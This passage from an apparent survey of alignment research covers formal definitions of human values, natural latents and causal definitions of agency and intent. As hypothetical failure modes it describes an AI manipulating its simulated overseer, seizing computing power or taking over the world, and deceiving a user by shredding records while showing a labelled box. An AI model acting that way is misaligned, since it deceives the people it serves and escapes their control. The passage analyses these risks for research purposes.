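U is the result of a fixed calculation, so no action can causally affect it. But H may simulate Earth, including the AI, and output a high number if the simulated AI behaves well. The real AI runs the same code as the simulated one, so it can reason as if its choice determines what the simulated AI does.

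As with QACI, the AI only has to make good guesses about the result. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a blog post, compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define but hard to compute exactly. Mathematicians can estimate that number as N/ln N, where N is 2^(2^100), with a relative error of only about 10^−30. No theorem gives such an estimate for U, so an AI would have to rely on ordinary knowledge of people, such as the fact that hardly anyone who thought carefully would approve of torture.

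As far as Christiano knew, the definition was the first precise goal to meet a "not terrible" standard, meaning that it doesn't obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursues it without restrictions. He didn't consider it an adequate solution to controlling AI. In his announcement, *Formalizing value extrapolation*, he warned that nobody would want to run an AI with these values, but hoped that a precise proposal would attract precise objections.

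### Objections to the 2012 definition

In the discussion below the announcement, one commenter pointed out that the AI might influence H, the simulated person. If H's output depends on what H predicts the AI will do, the AI might work out how to behave so that H chooses an easy goal. Another participant replied that H should refuse to simulate the AI, as with any other dangerous program, and should work out the answer without looking at what the AI does. H could simulate the AI later, after learning how to do so safely. The first commenter accepted this, but it means the definition is safe only if the simulated person has good judgment.

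A second worry was that the AI might be unable to work out anything useful about U. The same commenter illustrated this with a cryptographic hash, a short code that anyone can compute from a file but nobody can practically turn back into the file. If the definition contained only a hash of the brain recordings and an instruction to search for the recordings that match it, it would still define the same U. People who know where the hash came from could tell that torture probably rates badly under U, but an AI that has only the formula couldn't. Christiano answered that the AI could ask people, or use their understanding of each other. The commenter doubted that an early AI would have a usable model of a human, or that anyone could ask it about torture in formal terms.

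Today's language models weaken this objection, since they predict fairly well what people would say about torture. But they learned this from human writing, so an AI would still need a reason to connect the H in its formula with the people it has read about. It might also seize a huge amount of computing power to investigate U before it learns that U forbids harming people while doing so. One participant was less worried, because an AI smart enough to realize that taking over the world would raise U should also realize that it must do so without destroying anything.

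The conditions of the reflection are a harder problem to solve. A commenter compared them to locking somebody in a box for life to answer one moral question, which could produce resentment, mental illness or a wrong answer given out of spite. Christiano replied that H could create good surroundings and company. But he conceded that anyone who found an infinitely powerful computer would realise that the situation was hypothetical, and might then care more about hypothetical people. The simulated people might even put their own interests first and have the AI serve them instead of anyone real. H could also put off the question for ever, or make an early choice about the surroundings that shaped every later conclusion.

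Somebody has to choose the conditions for reflection, so more careful mathematics wouldn't help here. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* lists some of the choices, including whose brain to model, at what age, in what surroundings and for how long. Even deciding whether the person should be hungry is difficult. Hungry people are less charitable and think less clearly, but a person who had never been hungry might have less sympathy for those who are. *On the limits of idealized values* names circularity as one of the general problems with treating idealised judgements as authoritative. To pick the right conditions, the designers would already need some of the values that the reflection is supposed to supply.

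### The 2021 version: delegating one day at a time

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano and colleagues, 2021), a report on how to get an AI to reveal what it knows, sketched a definition that mostly avoids strange conditions. The definition assumes that people can already get honest answers to simple questions about the futures the AI is considering.

Ann starts by comparing possible versions of herself a day from now. She would rather hand her decisions to a version who has eaten and slept well than to one who has missed a meal. She doesn't have to judge the distant future. The AI then predicts which later person her chosen version would pick as a delegate, whom that delegate would pick, and so on for a very long time. The delegates can learn as they go, and any of them can choose someone wiser. The AI takes the action it predicts the last delegate would like most.

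A short chain may be enough for the storeroom, because Ann can see on Friday evening whether the room is empty and whether she still has her records. But if the system has thrown away a document she won't need until next spring, the chain has to extend to next spring for this to count against the plan.

The people in this chain live in the real world under the AI's protection, so they needn't spend centuries alone with an infinite computer. The AI only has to keep people safe, acquire resources and influence on their behalf, and put off large decisions until they are ready to make them. It doesn't have to predict in detail what distant people will think. The report argues that any AI capable of seeking power for itself would need most of the skills this requires, since it would have to plan for future copies of itself.

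Someone could still manipulate Ann in ways she wouldn't notice. The report describes a ten-second advertisement, chosen by a brilliant marketer, that leads its viewer to devote herself to paperclips five years later. As a defence, it proposes averaging over futures that look equally good to Ann beforehand. If she could have seen any of a thousand advertisements and only one has this effect, 999 of the thousand later Anns would oppose a world full of paperclips. The AI can therefore reject the plan without understanding how the advertisement works. But this defence depends on Ann being indifferent between the advertisements. If the marketer offers a free lunch with the harmful one, she has a reason to prefer that future.

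The definition also relies on assumptions that the 2012 version didn't need. It must be fairly easy to keep people safe and reasonably happy while AI systems compete for influence, and people must be willing to let the AI mostly wait. A delegate may also realise that the AI should have acted differently years earlier. The AI needs to learn this now, but a delegate who would never have existed under the better plan has a motive to keep quiet. Christiano and colleagues don't present the definition as fully precise, so it lacks the 2012 version's main advantage.

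A later comment in *How is ARC planning to use ELK*, on the plans of the group behind the report, goes further. It says that an AI should give people the time and safety to work out what they want, and that every proposal to replace ordinary moral deliberation with AI has seemed really bad.

### Deriving values from a model of the brain

June Ku's MetaEthical.AI is an attempt to define a person's values without simulating a long life. Ku describes it in *25 min talk on metaethical AI with questions from Stuart*. The proposal assumes unlimited computing power and a complete low-level causal model of the world, including the adult human brains in it. From this model, the AI infers in two stages what each brain believes and values.

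The first stage is to find a decision algorithm, a set of rules that turns perceptions into choices. Its steps must match the causal processes in the person's brain, and it should describe their behaviour as compactly as possible. It should also be charitable, in the philosophical sense of interpreting people as reasonable where possible. Like Kosoy's score, charity counts against the idea that Ann wants the opposite of everything she seems to want.

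The second stage gives the algorithm's symbols their meaning. The simplest symbols refer only to the brain's own sensory states, and others combine these through logic and causation, so that "the cause of this visual experience" can refer to a crate. One commenter doubted that what is inside a brain could be enough to determine such meanings, and gave the example of a thermostat. The same temperature-sensitive spring can control a heater or an air conditioner, so nobody can tell the thermostat's goal without seeing which one it is connected to. Ku replied that people refer to outside things by reasoning about the causes of what they sense, and that this reasoning takes place in the brain.

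The AI then looks for the standards the person uses to decide what to value, and works out what correct reasoning from those standards would imply. The result is a "rational utility function", which may differ a great deal from the person's stated opinions. This approach is Ku's main disagreement with Christiano, whose 2012 definition simulates the whole person, including their prejudices. Ku argues that centuries of simulation might only entrench those prejudices or drive the person subtly insane.

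But Ku's approach needs a sharp line between correct reasoning and bias, and one questioner wasn't convinced by its strong philosophical assumptions. The questioner also asked about people whose social position rewards them for refusing to reconsider their moral views. Ku would ignore such a refusal unless the person's deeper standards supported it. If the theory identified the wrong standards, the AI would override what these people say they want, and they would have no obvious way to correct it.

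*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) starts from psychology instead. Economists usually define preferences by choices, which Sotala thinks is too crude. In one experiment, three-year-olds could point at a tray of five treats or a tray of two, knowing that they would get the tray they didn't point at. They often pointed at the five, but it would be wrong to conclude that they preferred fewer treats. Choices also don't show why a person holds a value, which matters when circumstances change. American law once held that landowners owned the air above their land without limit. After the aeroplane was invented, Congress and the Supreme Court could restrict this right because they could see that flights did landowners little harm.

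Sotala's definition borrows from reinforcement learning, which studies how an agent learns from rewards. In that field, the value of a situation s is the reward that the agent can expect from there on:

V(s) = expected total of future rewards, starting from s.

Sotala suggests that people form concepts that group situations in which they have received rewards, and come to value those concepts for their own sake. The brain records this value at least partly as *affect*, the pleasant or unpleasant feeling attached to a concept. A person who has been attacked in a street may feel fear at the thought of walking there again, much as a learning program lowers the value it assigns to situations that lead to a bad one. An AI could map a person's concepts and the feelings attached to them, then use the map to rank outcomes.

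Sotala's approach needs far less than Ku's complete model of the brain, and psychologists could test parts of it. But Sotala admits that the theory doesn't yet make new predictions or fully explain why people act against their own higher aims. He concentrates on what people like rather than what they merely crave, and calls this a preliminary conjecture. When a person's values conflict, the AI would predict how the person would reason about them, but the outcome may depend on which dilemma the person considers first. Sotala suggests that the AI could nudge people towards whichever values are easiest to satisfy, provided their present values approve of the nudging. This could easily go wrong, because an optimiser would have a reason to find people's approval wherever it could.

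### When no ranking satisfies everyone's principles

All these definitions hope that reflection ends in a usable ranking of outcomes. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that for some questions no complete ranking is acceptable. He uses results by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about comparing populations of different sizes. The simplest one can be illustrated with invented numbers for people's welfare:

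1. Some population in which everyone has an excellent life is at least as good as any population, however large, of people whose lives are barely worth living. Let the first population be 1,000 people with a welfare of 100, and let "barely worth living" mean a welfare of 3 or less.
2. It doesn't make things worse to improve everyone's life and add people whose lives are worth living. So 1,000 people at 101 plus a million people at 1 is at least as good as the original 1,000 people.
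3. If the added group is large enough, it is at least as good for everyone to be equal at a level slightly above the worst-off. So 1,001,000 people at 2 is at least as good as the unequal population.
4. It is better for the same number of people to be equally well off at a higher level. So 1,001,000 people at 3 is better than 1,001,000 people at 2.

The last three principles together imply that 1,001,000 people at 3 is better than the original 1,000 at 100, which contradicts the first principle. Any complete and consistent ranking must therefore violate at least one of the four, whether programmers write it or a machine learns it from people's judgements.

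Eckersley proposes letting the AI treat some pairs of outcomes as incomparable. He proves that at least two comparisons in such a cycle must be left open, because if only one were open, the others would determine it. Alternatively, the AI could assign probabilities to several complete rankings. Each ranking violates at least one of the four principles, so the four probabilities of violation add up to at least 1, and at least one principle has a 25% or greater chance of being violated.

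The best reply is that people who reflected carefully might give up one of the principles, as some philosophers have. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build that choice into an AI while people disagree so much. The disagreement is a good reason for programmers not to make the choice themselves, but it doesn't show that people would fail to make it on reflection. The theorem does show that anyone who ends up with a complete ranking must have given up a principle that most people find obvious, and two sensible people might give up different ones. The theorem has little bearing on Ann's storeroom, because no plan there should change how many people exist.

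### Fixed targets and changing people

An AI with an incomplete ranking still has to act. Eckersley's options include doing nothing, asking a person and choosing at random, and he considers none of them ideal. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, includes this problem in a broader argument against fixed value targets. He combines three old philosophical problems: facts about what people choose don't settle what anyone ought to do, values such as liberty and equality may have no common scale, and a powerful AI changes the world in ways that alter what its instructions mean. For example, designers may define consent as a user's explicit approval. Users who later become emotionally attached to the system may then approve things they would otherwise have refused, and the definition would still count their approval as consent.

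Defenders of indirect normativity can answer that they fix a procedure and leave its conclusions open. CEV could replace its own procedure, and the delegates in the 2021 version can change their minds every day. Spizzirri considers a similar reply and objects that the procedure is also a specification. Philosophers disagree about which procedure is right, and a procedure designed before advanced AI may work badly once it exists. He wants AI systems whose values form through continuous interaction with people, but leaves open whether anyone can build one.

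Spizzirri is right that choosing a procedure involves a value judgement, but his alternative also requires one, since its designers would have to decide which interactions may change the system's values and which count as manipulation. The gap between facts and obligations is also less of an obstacle than he suggests. What Ann would want if she knew about the crate is a question of fact, though a difficult one. Deciding to build a system that serves her is the value judgement, and people can make that decision openly.

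Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that alignment has no clear definition. People disagree about what an AI should aim at, it is hard to find out what they want, and their wishes change, partly because of the AI systems they use. Großmann also warns that unless people fix their intention beforehand, they can reconstruct it afterwards and describe almost any bad result as unintended. He recommends judging an AI by what people intended and could have known at the time, as courts do in negligence cases.

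Definitions that appeal to what people would want if they knew more have a serious problem if they don't limit the extra knowledge. Suppose Ann's system moves the crate to a dry cellar, and a pipe bursts there a week later. If she had known about the pipe, she would have wanted the crate elsewhere, so a definition with no limit would count this accident as a failure to do what she wanted. A usable definition has to limit the knowledge, perhaps to facts the system could have discovered by Friday with reasonable effort, and "reasonable" then needs a definition too.

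Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling offer the best reply to Großmann's point about disagreement. They propose aligning AI with principles that people reach through a fair process. Großmann finds this more plausible than searching for one correct set of values, but says it moves the problem to defining a fair process. That is true, but the new problem may be easier, because people who disagree about values often accept the result of the same election or court case. Großmann also accepts that people can specify targets for narrow tasks, such as restricting an agent to approved actions. For example, Ann could give her system a list of places where it may put things and require it to ask her about everything else.

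## Defining a concept as a hidden variable that different world models share

An AI that has worked out what Ann would want on reflection still needs to know what in the world her wishes refer to. She cares about her staff's mood and her suppliers' goodwill, but she can only infer them from faces, voices and emails. Statisticians call such quantities *latent variables*, which someone infers within a model of the world and never observes directly.

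John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that people's values are mostly a function of latent variables in their own world models. He models a person as choosing the action a with the highest

E[u(Z) | a],

where Z stands for the latent variables and u for how much the person values each state they could be in. The average, E, uses the probabilities in the person's own model. An AI's model may contain nothing that matches Z. The pointers problem is to find which variables in the AI's model, or in the world itself, correspond to the person's latent variables, and to define "correspond".

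Sometimes nothing in the world corresponds to a hidden variable in a person's world model. Someone may want ghosts to be happy, but if there are no ghosts, no arrangement of matter would count as a happy ghost. The concept of a tree is a more promising candidate for a variable that different world models share. Trees grow in many places, and examining one helps to predict others, so Wentworth expects that even an alien with a radically different world model could recognise the pattern.

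### Why rankings and estimates are not enough

An AI could show people snapshots of possible worlds and ask them to rank the worlds. In Wentworth's example, one of these worlds has a genocide in an obscure country. Few of the snapshots show any sign of it, so people rank that world about as highly as a similar one without a genocide. They rank a world low only when its snapshots show mass graves, and those snapshots probably come from news reports. The AI may then learn that people prefer genocides to go unreported. Similarly, a photograph of Ann's empty storeroom looks the same whether her tax records are in the cellar or in a skip.

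People could rank the AI's actions instead, but then they would have to predict what each action does. They can't work out all the effects, and their world models may be wrong. Some actions may not fit into their models at all, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a premodern thinker's model.

Both methods make the AI optimise people's estimates of u(Z), which can differ greatly from u(Z). Suppose Ann gives an outcome 10 points if her tax records are safe and 0 if they aren't. In one plan, the AI moves the records to the cellar and Ann is 80% sure they are safe, so she estimates the plan's value at 8. In another, the AI shreds them and shows her a labelled box, which leaves her 99% sure, so her estimate is 9.9. An AI that maximises her estimate will choose the second plan, although its actual value is 0.

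Ann's behaviour is no better a guide, because it depends on the same estimates. It also shows nothing about how much she values things that her choices never affect, such as the happiness of strangers she will never meet. The AI therefore has to choose between Ann's world model, which includes her mistakes, and its own, which may contain none of the inputs to her utility function.

### Demski's clarifications

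Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, separated this mismatch between world models from several related problems in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021). One is that people can't evaluate whole outcomes, so somebody has to define what a better evaluation would be. Another is that programmers need a short description that leads an AI to human values without listing them all. A third is that the same behaviour is consistent with many different values, and a fourth is that even an AI that has learned people's values may find it easier to change them than to satisfy them. Demski reads Wentworth's post as mainly about the mismatch, with some discussion of how to improve people's evaluations.

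His example of a mismatch is depression. People talk about it as a single hidden condition, but many psychologists think it is a set of phenomena that reinforce one another. Suppose an AI models all these phenomena but has no variable for depression, and the people it serves want depression gone but can't follow its model. The AI shouldn't aim to convince them that depression has been cured, and it shouldn't adopt their cruder model either, because it would then treat depression less effectively.

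According to Demski, Wentworth would look for the most faithful translation between the two models. Demski objects that there may be no good translation, in which case the AI should fail gracefully instead of using the best one available. De Blanc's method of translating utility functions can't do this, because it always returns an answer. Demski would prefer the AI to use models that people themselves believe track depression well. For example, a patient may trust an excellent psychiatrist's judgement of how depressed she is more than her own. She believes the psychiatrist's estimates track how depressed she really is. If an AI aimed only to match her own estimates, it could succeed by misleading her.

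This lets an AI know more than the people it serves, which is an advantage over using their model. But the approach relies on people's judgement of whom to trust, and a persuasive AI could win trust it doesn't deserve.

Demski also gives a harder version of the ghost example, in which people believe they should be honest, work hard and not murder relatives because their ancestors' ghosts want it. If they learned that there were no ghosts, they might keep the rules and drop the explanation, give up every value they had explained by ghosts, or keep only some of those values. They might not trust their first reaction. They would need help with the philosophy, which a translation between world models can't provide.

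### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) addresses a narrower question that has a mathematical answer. Suppose Ann and an AI both make predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and agree on the probability of every combination of observations. Ann explains the observations with a latent (hidden) variable Λ (lambda), and the AI uses a different one, Γ (gamma). The question is when Ann can be certain that Λ can be computed from Γ, whatever Γ is.

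Their answer uses two conditions. The first is *mediation*, which means that X₁ and X₂ are independent given the variable:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

For someone who knows Λ, observing X₁ then gives no further help in predicting X₂. The other condition is *redundancy*, which means that either part alone determines the variable:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A *natural latent* is a variable that meets both conditions. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium nearly does. One small region of the gas is enough to estimate it precisely, and once the temperature is known, the exact state of that region is almost no help in predicting the state of a distant one. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* gives a simpler example. Alice draws random green and purple lines, copies only the green ones and sends the copy to Bob, who adds random purple lines of his own. The green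 lines are a natural latent of the two pictures, because either picture shows them and the pictures have nothing else in common.

The theorem is that if Λ is a natural latent and Γ meets the mediation condition, then Λ is a function of Γ. Ann doesn't need to know anything else about the AI's model. But the assumptions are demanding. The AI has to agree with Ann's probabilities for X₁ and X₂, which it won't if it predicts them much better than she does, and its latent variables have to explain every statistical link between X₁ and X₂.

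### Why the theorem holds

Given Γ, the two parts are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But both equal Λ, so they always agree. Two independent quantities can always agree only if each has one possible value, so Γ must determine Λ. If Γ left a 50% chance each of Λ = 0 and Λ = 1, for instance, f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) would disagree half the time.

No condition weaker than redundancy would guarantee that Ann's variable Λ can be computed from whatever latent variable the AI uses. The AI could use X₁ itself, which trivially meets the mediation condition because someone who already knows X₁ can't learn more about it from X₂. The AI could also use X₂. Λ must therefore be computable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

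The proof doesn't use the fact that Λ itself meets the mediation condition, so any redundant variable is computable from Γ, however little information it contains. Mediation ensures that Λ contains everything the two parts have in common, so any two natural latents of the same parts determine each other.

Real variables seldom meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. Suppose each part alone leaves at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about Λ, and the two parts still share at most ε_med bits of information once Γ is known. Then

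H(Λ | Γ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red,

where H(Λ | Γ) is the uncertainty about Λ that remains for someone who knows Γ. Small violations of the conditions therefore make the translation only slightly uncertain.

### Two batches of 1,000 coin flips

Suppose one machine makes coins that land heads 40% of the time, and another makes coins that land heads 60% of the time. Ann flips a coin from one of them in two batches of 1,000. Given the machine, the batches are independent, so mediation holds exactly. Redundancy almost holds, because either batch is almost certainly enough to identify the machine. A 40% coin averages 400 heads per batch, and 500 would be more than six standard deviations away. Another model might explain the flips by the coin's shape or its distribution of weight. If that model's variables account for the resemblance between the batches, they also determine which machine made the coin,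 except for a tiny error.

Wentworth and Lorell work through a harder case, in which the coin's bias is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Knowing the second batch of flips leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side comes up more often in the first, almost all of it from coins that are nearly fair. The bias meets the mediation condition exactly, so the theorem guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the winning side. The actual figure is about 0.04 bits.

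The winning side is redundant but isn't a natural latent, because it omits most of what the batches have in common. The exact bias captures what they have in common but isn't redundant, because it can be estimated from 1,000 flips only to within about 0.03. Rounding the bias gives variables between these two. The figures below are approximate.

| Variable | Uncertainty left by one batch (redundancy error) | Information the batches still share (mediation error) |
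|---|---|---|
| Whether the bias is above one half | 0.04 bits | 2.9 bits |
| Which of 10 equal ranges contains the bias | 0.3 bits | 1.0 bits |
| Which of 100 equal ranges contains the bias | 2.3 bits | 0.02 bits |

The batches share about 3.9 bits in all, so none of these variables comes very close to meeting both conditions. Natural latents work best when things fall into clearly separate kinds, such as coins from two machines.

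Under a looser, "stochastic" form of redundancy, each part can leave the variable uncertain, as long as the other part adds almost nothing. One comment on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) gives the example of a mirror that fogs up and skin that gets goose pimples at about the same temperatures. Either one gives nearly all the information about the temperature that both would give together, but neither reveals the exact temperature. The post tried to prove that whenever such a variable exists, there is also one that meets the strict conditions about as well. In the example, the strict variable is whether the temperature is in the range that produces both effects. One step in the proof turned out to be invalid. A computer-checked proof followed in August 2026, but it allows the strict variable's error to be many times larger.

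### "Human", "instruction" and "intended outcome"

Redundancy holds well for "human". Let X₁ be a person's hand and X₂ the same person's face. Either is nearly always enough to tell that the thing is human, so any model that fully explains the correlation between hands and faces has the information needed to recognise humans. Mediation fails because a hand and a face also share age, sex and skin colour. The natural latent of this pair, if one exists, contains all of these, and "human" is only one of many things that can be computed from it.

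This definition may fit humans as a kind more closely. Let X₁ and X₂ be two large groups of unrelated people, and let Λ be the facts about typical human anatomy and abilities. Either group is enough to learn Λ, and Λ explains most of what the groups have in common, though shared history and ancestry explain some of it too. But these facts don't settle whether an embryo counts as human, or whether a fresh corpse does when it still has a human hand and face.

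The words of Ann's instruction are also easy to establish, because the phone system's recording, the AI's transcript and Ann's memory all contain them. Whether she meant them as an order is a little harder to establish. Her tone in the recording suggests that she did, and so does her email on Thursday asking how the storeroom is coming along, which she probably wouldn't have sent if she had been joking.

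An intention that leaves little trace outside one person's head can fail the redundancy condition completely. Suppose the call leaves the AI with 1.16 bits of uncertainty about what Ann meant by "clear", as in the earlier example where ten colleagues disagreed. If she did nothing else that day that depended on that meaning, the record of the rest of her day doesn't reduce the uncertainty at all. An AI could predict both the call and the rest of her day perfectly without any variable for her intention. Two regions of her brain might both encode the intention, but the AI would have to observe and model them.

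Asking Ann what she meant would create the missing trace, because both her reply and her memory would then contain the answer. Her reply would probably reveal an intention she already had about the tax records, but she has never considered the wall shelves, so the question may cause her to form one.

Researchers have done little to test the theory on concepts like these. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) says that work on natural latents repeatedly uses gases, dogs and biased coins as examples, and very rarely deals with anything as fuzzy as friendship or loyalty. It proposes a standard set of test concepts, from balls and oranges to monogamy and consciousness. One commenter suggests adding "chair", but doubts that it is a natural concept, because stools, rocking chairs and airplane seats have little in common except that one person can sit on them. "Instruction" may be similar, since instructions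 share a use but hardly any physical form. Another suggestion is "honesty". Ant traps deceive ants, but people don't usually call the person who sets one dishonest, perhaps because the word implies that the behaviour is bad.

### Do separately trained models form matching concepts?

The theorem gives conditions under which concepts must be translatable, but only experiments can show how far real models share concepts. Wentworth and Lorell point to some everyday evidence that people share them. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have ruled out nearly all possible meanings before they hear the word.

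The most direct recent test on language models is *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026). It uses sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable concept. Researchers normally train a separate dictionary for every model. Ognev and colleagues trained a single one for four models of about a billion parameters each, from different developers:

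1. They ran the same text through all four models and matched up the passages, since each model divides text into different units.
2. They gave each model its own encoder into the dictionary and its own decoder out of it.
3. They made all the models use the same features for each passage. Half the time the models chose these jointly, and half the time one model chose alone.
4. They trained the system to reconstruct each model's activations from its own features and also from those of the other models.

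The shared dictionary kept 96.6% of the explained variance that separate dictionaries achieved. When its features were selected for each model independently, feature strengths correlated 1.8 times as strongly across models as when separate dictionaries were matched afterwards. New models could also be attached to the frozen dictionary, including one that a different company released after the training had ended. Models attached this way correlated with the original four as well as if they had been included in the training from the start.

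These results show that one vocabulary of features can describe several models well, but not that the models would have arrived at it independently, because the training explicitly rewarded sharing. When each feature had a single label for all the models, automatic labelling gave clear descriptions in only about a tenth of cases, similar to the rate for separate dictionaries. The models also used the features somewhat differently. Scores for how a feature relates to a model's input and output had average correlations across models of only 0.52 and 0.48, respectively.

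Models trained on different kinds of data agree much less. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that neural networks converge on a common representation of reality as they grow, whether they learn from text, images or sound. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues tested this with captioned pictures in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026). For each picture, they used an image model to find the ten most similar pictures and a language model to find the ten captions most similar to its own. They then counted how many of those captions belonged to those pictures.

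The share of neighbours that matched between an image model and a language model fell from 13.5% with 1,024 pairs to choose from, as in the original study, to 0.8% with 15 million. When both models worked with text, or both with images, the match stayed between 35% and 62% in the larger collections. Two models may agree in a small collection because it contains only one other car. With more cars to choose from, the image model may pick one in the same pose while the language model picks a caption about the same make.

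Agreement on broad categories remained stable as the collection grew, so the models share a coarse picture of the world. Longer captions increased their agreement, but the gain levelled off at 100 to 250 words, which suggests that missing detail isn't the main cause of the remaining disagreement. Koepke and colleagues also argue that the agreement on close neighbours that Gröger's group found is coarse, because it was also measured on small collections.

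Theory doesn't settle how much convergence to expect. Ziyin and Chuang explain a proof that two deep linear networks of different sizes, trained on different data, learn the same representation up to a rotation. This is striking because most of the equally good solutions lack this property. But linear networks are far simpler than language models, and the proof also suggests at least six ways the agreement can fail.

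Coarse agreement between models may be enough to define "human" in ordinary cases, but embryos and brain-dead patients depend on fine distinctions, where agreement is weakest. Language models learn largely from text that people wrote, so their agreement may come from that shared source and might not extend to an AI that learned mostly from physical sensors.

### Finding a shared concept and tying a goal to it

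Even if an AI's variables determine a human concept, somebody has to find the function that computes the concept from them. The theorem guarantees that this function exists, but it doesn't show how to find it or limit how long it takes to run. For example, a model could store the identity of the coin's machine in encrypted form and still satisfy the theorem. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still need to work out which words refer to which natural latents, over which parts of the world.

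There may also be far too many candidates. Robert Adragna points out that any group within a collection of dogs may have a natural latent of its own, such as whatever three-legged grey dogs have in common, and twenty dogs form more than a million groups. Natural latents also exist at many levels of detail, so the theory doesn't determine which level of abstraction to privilege, a question the computer scientist Adam Chlipala has raised. A limit on memory might favour the concepts most useful for prediction, but some things that are important to Ann, such as the location of her tax records, help to predict very little.

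Connecting the concept to a goal is a separate engineering problem. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, describes the hope that researchers could "retarget" an AI's search by finding the component that represents what the AI is searching for and replacing its contents with the concept they want. For a diamond maximiser, that concept would be the AI's own variable for diamond. The plan requires the AI to have such a component, and a model that has learned thousands of separate habits may not have one. The entry estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work on natural abstractions full time.

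A successful connection could still fail once the AI acts on it. Mediation and redundancy are conditions on the probabilities of observations, and an optimiser's actions change those probabilities. For example, an AI could fill warehouses with realistic mannequins to raise its count of humans. Hands and faces would then no longer reveal whether something was human, and the conditions that made the concept translatable would fail.

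## Causal definitions of agent, intention, harm and following instructions

Some concepts depend on what would have happened otherwise. Roughly, a broom that carries water has caused a death only if the victim would have lived had the broom stayed still. Ann's system obeys her only if it would have acted differently if she had given it a different instruction. Structural causal models give such statements an exact meaning, and researchers have used them to define agents, intentions, harm and obedience.

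### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a set of variables with an equation for each one that gives its value in terms of its direct causes. Background factors that the model doesn't explain have probabilities instead of equations. Suppose Ann's system can move the crate of tax records to the cellar (M = 1) or leave it where it is (M = 0). A pipe in the cellar may burst (P = 1), and the records may get wet (W = 1). If E is a background factor that equals 1 with a probability of 1%, the equations are

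P = E and W = M × P.

An *intervention*, written do(M = 1), sets a variable directly and leaves the other equations unchanged. Here the records have a 1% chance of getting wet under do(M = 1) and no chance under do(M = 0).

A counterfactual question starts from what actually happened. Suppose the system moved the crate and the records got wet. To find out what would have happened otherwise:

1. Use the facts to work out the background factors. Since M = 1 and W = 1, E must be 1.
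2. Set M to 0.
3. Recalculate everything with the same background factors. The pipe still bursts, but W = 0.

So the records would have stayed dry. Statistics alone usually aren't enough to answer such questions, because nobody can observe the same crate both in the cellar and upstairs at the same time.

### Agents

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. Let m describe how a system's actions affect the world, and let π(m) be the rule by which the system acts once it has had the chance to learn about m. Roughly, the system is an agent if

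π(m) ≠ π(m′) for some m and m′.

In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse has a 75% chance of reaching the square it chose and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese has a 90% chance of being on the right and is otherwise on the left. Going right therefore finds the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%, and going left with a probability of 30%. If an experimenter puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time instead, these figures swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change goes left. The mouse is an agent because it adapts in this way, whereas a rock that happens to block a pipe isn't, because it wouldn't change its shape if the pipe were wider.

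A thermostat isn't an agent by itself either. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat keeps operating as before. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues similarly conclude that in reinforcement learning the training process is an agent, while the finished policy generally isn't, because it no longer changes. This could be a problem for defining an AI's programmers as the agents that caused its code to exist, since the training process might then count as a programmer.

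*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the method finds an agent in the mouse example when the model includes variables for m, but not in essentially the same model without them. The method also assumes some variables represent utilities. The paper instead proposes a graded measure based on how accurately someone can predict a system's behaviour by supposing it pursues a goal.

### Intentions

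An agent that drops its plan once a result is certain anyway was presumably acting for the sake of that result. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, turn this idea into a definition. Let EU(a) be the expected utility of action a by the agent's own beliefs and preferences. The agent intends to affect a set of outcomes O by doing a if

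EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, with O fixed as it would be under a) for some alternative a′,

and no smaller set of outcomes would be enough. Each outcome in the set then counts as intended.

The verdict can depend on which alternatives the modeller allows. In one of their examples, a donor can fund programme 1, which supports five schools and four clinics, or programme 2, which supports two schools and five clinics. Each school or clinic is worth one point to him, and running either programme subtracts one point. Programme 1 scores 8, programme 2 scores 6 and doing nothing scores 0, so he picks programme 1.

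If the only alternative is doing nothing, that alternative scores 5 with five schools guaranteed and 4 with four clinics guaranteed. It reaches 9 and beats programme 1 only when both are guaranteed, so the donor intends both, as common sense suggests. But if programme 2 is also an alternative, guaranteeing the five schools is enough, because programme 2 would then score 5 + 5 − 1 = 9. The definition then implies that the donor intends to support only the schools. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner avoid this by letting the modeller choose the set of alternatives, often just the default action.

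Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, point out that under this earlier definition an agent can intend outcomes that it doesn't believe it can influence. In their version, an agent that does a intends to cause outcome o if

EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, with o guaranteed) for some other action a′.

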